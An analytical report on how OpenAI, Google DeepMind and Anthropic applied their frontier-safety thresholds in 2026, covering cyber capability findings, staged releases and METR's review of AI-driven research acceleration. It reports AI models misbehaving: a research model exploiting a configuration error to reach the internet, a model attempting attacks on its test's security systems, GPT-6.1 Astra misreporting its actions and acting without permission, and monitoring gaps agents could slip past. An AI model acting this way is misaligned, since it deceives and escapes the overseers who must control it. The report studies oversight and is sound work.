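On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced an earlier, hedged assessment with the statement "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

This time OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

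Experts then examined how Astra performed against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single web file let it escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a score near a threshold, since Astra produced the attacks that the threshold describes. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern a browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence, but its formal finding still rested on an inference from a few systems to many. A company that waited until its model had broken into many critical systems would be waiting too long, and OpenAI had far better grounds for the inference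 than in August.

OpenAI's obligations changed more than its behaviour did. Once it found that Astra was Critical, its framework clearly required adequate safeguards during development and before release, as well as a halt until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did not announce a new halt. It had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation, though it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It judged in the same announcement that declared Astra Critical that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release.

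The terms of release were new. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to limit access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they could interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the company would not give a date for the broad release.

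OpenAI restricted its research most while the danger was uncertain, and had loosened some restrictions by the time it considered the danger established. This is reasonable if its safeguards had improved enough by then, because the purpose of the pause was to make the work secure. It also means the outcome depended more on whether OpenAI was right about its safeguards than on how dangerous Astra was.

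The evidence on that point was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but other safeguards still had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra never did, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

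Containment failed again within weeks. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

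### The model OpenAI did not release

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just called its "most aligned". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview.

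These findings concern how the model tends to behave, while the capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do. No level of deception counts as High or Critical, so no threshold required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for the reasons Jain gave.

OpenAI's framework can create such a duty indirectly. When a model is High or Critical in any area, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against the model itself causing severe harm. One way to meet this requirement is to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable in cybersecurity as its predecessor, and its dishonesty undermined the case for its safeguards, OpenAI could not have released it under the framework. But the framework sets no figure for "sufficiently minimal" and allows OpenAI to rely on other protections, such as effective monitoring, so OpenAI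 could have argued for release without breaking a published rule.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November, however, the company listed Astra among the models it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI had introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for Astra, but it applied before wider use inside the company, not before a public release.

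OpenAI had published no clear trigger for acting on GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, but it cancelled the release, a stronger response than it had made to the Critical finding. The cancellation was tolerable for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, the company hoped to train the same base model further, and customers dislike an assistant that misreports its own actions. The case is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would do so if OpenAI had no recent model to sell instead.

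### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI instead proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such a case could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

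Under this proposal, the people who wanted to continue a run would have to explain why it was safe, even if nobody had found that the model had crossed a capability threshold. An uncertain result would weaken their case. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, most of OpenAI's duties begin only once it has concluded that a model is High or Critical.

The guidelines cover how developers contain and monitor a model and train it to behave. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should set thresholds that would block further progress, and should track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide that reasoning from monitors. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model.

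OpenAI also proposed giving several senior managers a veto over each run, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. Mowshowitz welcomed the plan but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power would not be limited to one level of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if its safeguards had stopped it, and doubted that the full list would be a sufficient safety case for a much more intelligent system.

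By November, OpenAI described some of this as current practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also now considered it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access. But the company still decides whether the combined protections are sufficient, and it wrote only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

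Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a plan that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each set capability limit. For the first limit, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers take precautions without falling behind. It cited its own training pause, which it began without knowing whether its competitors had comparable rules. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the limits.

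OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A numerical limit would be less vague than phrases such as "appears likely" or "cannot rule out". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its perplexity changing enough to trigger a response.

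## Google DeepMind's early warning thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about models that might already have reached a danger level. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tries to react earlier. It sets an early warning threshold below each danger level and promises to respond when a model crosses it. A Gemini model first crossed one of these thresholds in spring 2025.

### Two lines for each danger

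Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that dates from May 2024, sets critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm if nobody takes protective measures. The framework has CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the cyberattack CCL if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

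Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the CCL. It tests a new model before its first outside release, and tests later versions only if they are notably more capable. A model could therefore reach a CCL between two rounds of tests, and the alert is meant to go off before that happens. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety margin, which the European Union's Code of Practice also uses. Google may adjust the alert thresholds if models improve so fast that the gap no longer seems wide enough.

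Google promises to "assess the proximity of the model to the CCL and analyze the risk posed" when a model reaches an alert threshold. It will involve inside and outside experts "as needed" and use the results to draw up and apply a response plan. Most plans will focus on the protections Google uses for models at a CCL, which are tighter security for the model's weights and safeguards against misuse. But if Google finds the risks acceptable and the model still far from the CCL, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold".

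The framework sets no deadline for the assessment or the plan, and names nobody who must approve them. An alert does not oblige Google to delay a release or pause training. Google considers a model acceptable for release if its assessment indicates that the model has not reached a CCL or one of the lesser levels it introduced in 2026. If a model has reached one, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an outside release, but Google does not identify that body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new section on governance "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

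The lesser levels, called tracked capability levels, concern harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and use what it knows about its own situation. These levels bind Google more firmly than an alert does, because a model that reaches one needs the governance body's approval before release. Cybersecurity has no tracked capability level, so the alert is the only threshold below the CCL.

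Google has also described a stricter rule for doubtful cases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that when the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and protects it accordingly. Anthropic had a similar rule-out standard for Claude Opus 4. But Google described its rule in a report on a single model and did not write it into version 3.1 of the framework, where the duties depend on whether the assessment "indicates" that a model has reached a level.

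### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that critics said Google had broken promises it made to the United States government and at an international summit.

When Google did publish the card, it said the model's performance on cyberattack tasks was "strong enough that it has passed our early warning alert threshold" (quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but thought it "possible that subsequent revisions in the next few months" would. It had accelerated its work on protections and was "putting in place our response plan".

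People had therefore been using the model for at least a week before they could learn about the alert, and Google was still putting its plan in place when it told them. Neither the delay nor the unfinished plan broke the rule on alerts in version 3.1, which doesn't require Google to finish a plan before release.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes two groups of cyber tests that Google used in this period. The first consisted of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. They ranged from undergraduate to professional difficulty and mainly tested whether a model could carry out attacks by itself. The second, called the key skills benchmark, tested how much a model could help a human attacker. It covered finding information about a target, building tools, using tools and staying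 hidden.

The alert concerned help to human attackers. According to Newman and colleagues, this meant help that could cut an attacker's overall costs by a factor of ten or more. To estimate such savings, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It asked one or two experts on each attack to estimate the cost of every phase, and it estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

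The key skills benchmark had 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard ones. Google gave a model 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is sensible for a warning test because a real attacker can also try many times. But solving six hard challenges does not directly show how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and judged whether the model had reached the CCL.

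### From Deep Think to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card dates from August 2025, set off the same cyber alert and was the first Gemini model to set off the one for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind reports that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN critical capability level (CCL), but that further analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met".

Google revised the framework in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments. Its score on a test about faults in virology procedures did not change significantly. Google attributed the different outcome to a framework that was "more appropriately calibrated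 to real world harm".

Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it offered little beyond what the web provides. Outside testers found that it could save trained users time but helped people with less training only minimally and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which some novices used AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and saw no evidence of dangerous uplift.

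Google kept its protections in place as a precaution, so changing the threshold had little practical effect this time. Still, an alert threshold reassures outsiders less if the company can recalibrate it after a model reaches it. Google could show that the change was a correction and not merely convenient by applying the new threshold to Deep Think as well and publishing the result.

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. It found an unintended shortcut in two, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted both. Google had expected the benchmark to become too easy, so it had built a harder set of 13 challenges with an outside partner. These simulate complete attacks, in which a model might have to study a target, break in, map the network and break in again. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google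 concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL, and said it would "continue to deploy mitigations".

Running the harder test is a good example of how a developer should respond to an alert, because it addressed a question that could not be answered with the easier test. But the alert is either on or off. When Gemini went from solving half of the hard challenges to nearly all of them, Google's obligations stayed the same because its models had already crossed the alert threshold. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the cyber alert threshold and below the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

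### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's findings became more worrying and harder to interpret with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three levels (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Gemini 4 Argon*): the CCL for cyberattacks, the CCL for CBRN weapons as it applies to biology, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

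"Cannot rule out approaching" is a weaker finding than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", the label that calls for protection. Read literally, it is even weaker than an alert, which is meant to go off when a model is approaching a CCL. The statement about stealth is even more hedged. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching that level, which it defines as the point at which it "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further protections. Mowshowitz also found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". He noted that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, with unclear effects on the results, which makes its distance from any of these levels harder to estimate.

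Google's response was much clearer than its finding. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave Argon only to vetted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind programme, and planned to extend access to paying developers and subscribers before a wider release. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that, before general release, Google wanted to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and against attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads, its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the isolated environments in which the model runs. The trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails.

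Google was far more careful with Argon than it had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its rule on alerts did not require a staged release. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

### What an alert is worth

The strength of Google's design is that it can trigger a response when a model may soon become dangerous, without Google having to establish that it already is. Anthropic has a similar early warning threshold for AI research, which METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed. A warning also gives a developer time to prepare its protections, as Anthropic did before releasing Opus 4.

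After an alert, Google is obliged only to study the model and write a plan, and it decides what goes into the plan after seeing the results. The company could wait a year, conclude that the model was still far from the Critical Capability Level (CCL), and move the alert threshold without breaking any promise in the framework. The framework would demand much more of Google if it set a date for the assessment, named a person responsible for it, and required a minimum set of safeguards until it was finished.

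Google also sets both thresholds. Newman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins to allow for uncertainty, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. Outside involvement would make it harder for Google to move a threshold just because a model had crossed it, but outsiders would have the same weak evidence about how far a model is from causing harm.

### Warning levels based on bottlenecks

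That evidence is especially weak in biology, where nobody can ethically test whether a model can take a new weapon from design to use. A 2026 proposal would keep Anthropic's two biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, as red lines and add warning levels between them.

The case for it starts from a difference in the evidence each conclusion requires. A developer needs evidence that a model can help with almost the whole process to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to one step that the model cannot do or that nobody has tested. Even honest evaluators will therefore tend to find that a model has not crossed the threshold. Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro followed this pattern, finding the model's information on CBRN weapons accurate and "occasionally actionable", but not complete or detailed enough to reach the CCL.

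The new levels would concern bottlenecks, the difficult steps that stop people from making such a weapon. A developer could measure how much faster people complete a step with the model's help, or how much human correction the model needs. It would decide in advance how large an improvement, such as a halving of the time, would call for stronger protections. If participants in a trial then finished the step in a third of the time, the developer would have to strengthen its protections or justify not doing so, even if the model could not help with later steps. Google dismissed the uplift it found in Gemini 3 Pro partly because the uplift was mostly saved time. Under this proposal, a large enough time saving could trigger a response by itself.

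Google's older cyber challenges already test individual bottlenecks, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them but could not complete a full attack, so warnings based on bottlenecks may come well before a model is dangerous. Such warnings are better suited to triggering protections that do little harm if applied by mistake, such as classifiers or restricted access, than to triggering a halt in development.

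One objection is that more levels give developers and their critics more to argue over. Each level needs a definition, a test and a margin, and a developer can dispute or revise all three. Google now has alerts, tracked levels, CCLs and a label for models it cannot clear, yet its summary of Argon's results used a phrase that matches none of them.

The proposal partly addresses this objection by using quantities such as time, which are harder to dispute than words like "significant". Disputes about a lower level should also matter less, because the response is smaller. But this works only if each level has a definite response. If reaching a level leads only to another assessment, adding more levels will mostly produce more assessments, and Google would achieve more by committing to specific protections at its existing alert thresholds.

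## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has an early warning threshold based on the factor by which its own AI speeds up the company's progress, whereas Google's alert thresholds depend on test scores that experts have to interpret. By autumn 2026, the best estimates of Anthropic's speedup factor were so close to the threshold that neither Anthropic nor METR could say with confidence whether the company had crossed it.

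### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic is concerned about AI that helps build its own successors. If Claude takes over a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system develops its successor without human involvement. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping build the next.

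According to Rodriguez, Anthropic will reach the threshold when AI enables the company to make "two years of progress in one". The doubling has to come from AI, so Anthropic would not cross the threshold if it doubled its pace by hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In its August 2026 risk report, the company measured itself against a twofold speedup. A number is easier to check than "dramatically", at least for anyone with Anthropic's internal data. But a company that has sped up by a factor of 1.9 faces much the same risk as one that has sped up by 2.1.

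Rodriguez writes that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. A rival or a government that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research, and a company whose models do much of its research needs to notice if one of them misbehaves. Crossing the threshold would also affect the promises to delay development that remain in version 3.0, since they cover only models of this kind.

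If the protections must be ready by the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it has to start work on them while it still expects to be below it. Security work takes months, so a company that waited to confirm the crossing before starting would be late. In this respect the threshold resembles OpenAI's promise to add safeguards for a model it forecasts will become Critical.

### The public and private versions of the August report

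Anthropic's second risk report covered February to July 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software. The company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe AI was making it twice as fast.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it was noticeably less confident in this rating than before because its models had saturated its best tests of individual research tasks. Those tests had been a fairly direct way to show that a model could not do a researcher's job. Without them, the company's case depended much more on its estimate of its own speed, which is harder to measure.

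Anthropic stated in its published report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". It was less certain in a private version that it let METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

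The two versions don't contradict each other, because a best estimate slightly below 2 can still leave a substantial chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic left that chance out of the public version, even though it is what matters under a rule-out standard. A reader applying that standard to the public version would probably have concluded that Anthropic didn't have to respond, but the private version would have led the same reader to conclude that it did.

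METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In Anthropic's defence, the company gave METR the document that made this criticism possible, and it had reason to report a figure below 2 because it suspected its own estimate was too high.

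Within a month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and gave this as his first reason for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He did not announce that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. But he is one of the two people who decide whether the company's case for safety is adequate, so his view of the pace matters more than most people's.

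### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published two documents on 5 November. One was its review of the August report, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The other was a broader assessment of how fast the company was progressing in October.

METR had done a smaller version of this work before. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of the February risk report, in which it found the argument about automated research inadequately supported, and an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. METR's criticism had therefore already led Anthropic to revise a risk report, which is useful but different from getting Anthropic to change how it develops its models.

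Anthropic provided far more material for the autumn assessment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, and records of what AI agents had spent on those tasks. It had historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, both in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and in reinforcement learning. It also had figures on computing power, staff numbers and the amount of code teams produced, as well as internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with two researchers it considered Anthropic's best informed on the subject.

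METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Anthropic withheld some information METR requested that it considered too sensitive. Still, METR called the access unprecedented, and Brinsa reports that it exceeded the evaluators' expectations.

The public can check much less of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

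The redactions made METR's work harder to check, but an account of exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace might help other companies double theirs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made both points in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, and he also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for the redactions. That reason is weaker, because commercial secrecy protects Anthropic whether or not publication would be dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which reason lay behind a particular redaction.

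### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, so it can compare models too far apart in ability for one test to measure both. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

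This result depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The estimate rose from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9 with the newer internal models.

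Without Anthropic's cooperation, then, outsiders would have had little chance of telling whether the threshold had been crossed. The finding also contradicted several informed people's expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected to find.

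The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the estimate look more precise than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how task difficulty was distributed. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these fitted the data about equally well.

Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report two reasons 1.9 could be too high. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade, and may not extend to the messier work that makes up much of research. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been understated, which would make the recent pace look faster. Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 that could have had this effect.

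METR therefore also relied on evidence besides the index, some of which it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some of their colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

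The threshold requires a particular cause as well as a faster pace, so METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

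Other numbers in the debate sound more dramatic but measure different things. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very loose evidence. People are often poor judges of their own speed, and someone who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

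Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate researchers' total output from how much code they produced. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated that, if each line was as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

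Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily meet Anthropic's threshold, because the company's progress could easily speed up by much less. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments, and extra ideas are often worth less than the first ones.

### How likely it was that Anthropic had crossed

METR called a crossing of the threshold "plausible" without giving a probability. The rough estimate below is this report's own calculation from METR's published interval.

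Suppose the true acceleration is equally likely to be above or below 1.9. A lognormal distribution suits it because it is a ratio, and each side needs its own spread because the interval is lopsided. The upper end of the 95% interval, 2.8, is 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, so one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln(2.8 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 1.96, or about 0.198. The threshold of 2 is ln(2 ÷ 1.9), or about 0.051, above the centre. That is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives a 40% chance that the pace has more than doubled.

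If there is a 40% chance of a crossing, whether Anthropic has to act depends on the standard of proof. A "more likely than not" standard would let it carry on as before, but a rule-out standard would require it to act, because it could hardly describe a 40% chance as unlikely.

This calculation counts the whole acceleration, but the threshold concerns only the part that AI caused. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, a gain of 0.9. If AI was responsible for 80% of that gain, it contributed 0.72, so the figure to compare with the threshold is about 1.7. At that share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to double the earlier pace.

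A stricter method compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be today without AI. If the other causes added 0.18, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have multiplied that pace by about 1.6, and Anthropic's total pace would have to reach 2.67 times the old one before AI's multiplier reached 2.

| How the doubling is counted | Central figure | Total acceleration needed | Chance of a crossing |
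|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace against the earlier pace, whatever the cause | 1.9 | 2.00 | 40% |
| The earlier pace plus AI's share of the gain | 1.7 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Today's pace against today's pace without AI | 1.6 | 2.67 | 4% |

These percentages are far too simplified to settle anything. Calculating them this way assumes that the 80% is exact, that a confidence interval gives the probability of the true value, and that METR's model is sound. Allowing for the doubts about the model would raise the two lower figures in particular, because a wider distribution has more of its probability far from the centre. If METR's overall judgement of "around twice" replaced the 1.9, the first figure would be about 50%.

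That last change shows a weakness of "more likely than not" as a standard here. Whether Anthropic had to act would depend on whether the best estimate was 1.9 or slightly above 2, a difference far too small for METR or anyone else to measure. A standard of one chance in ten is less sensitive to such small changes. It would require action under the first two ways of counting, and Anthropic could continue only under the strictest one.

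The method of counting affects the result at least as much as the standard of proof does. Rodriguez's description of the threshold fits the second row best, while Benzinga's account, in which Anthropic compares its speed with what it would be without AI, fits the third. So a developer that adopts a numerical threshold also needs to state what it is comparing. Otherwise two people could agree on all of METR's findings and on the standard of proof, and still disagree about whether a response is due.

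Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than "plausible". She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it "looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". This does not conflict with METR's review, which judged the models of mid-July, because she was responding to an assessment of Anthropic in October. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 between those dates.

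### A plausible crossing with a low risk

METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. An early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. According to METR's broader assessment, AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people, who remained in charge of the work. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

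METR was more worried about the next models. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and it thought there was a significant risk that progress would accelerate again. It was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot easily check whether METR missed one.

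The delay before outside findings are published makes a low current risk less reassuring. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July just over 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it could have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. A developer that waits for an outside reviewer to confirm that it has crossed the threshold could therefore be acting on evidence about models it has already replaced.

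On 9 November, four days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In its system card, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic called its own negative finding uncertain. This statement was more candid than the "not yet" in the public version of Anthropic's August report, but it did not indicate what the uncertainty should lead to.

Under the rule-out standard that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, an uncertain finding that a model had not crossed the threshold would have been enough to require a response. Now much more depends on the judgement of Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who, according to Brinsa, is McCandlish. McCandlish replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

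### Delays in training and release

By then, Anthropic had already begun to slow down by delaying the pretraining of a new model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay as news on 30 November, but techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company told investors that it had "recently" put off the pretraining "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. It listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

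In a passage of his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models. It therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

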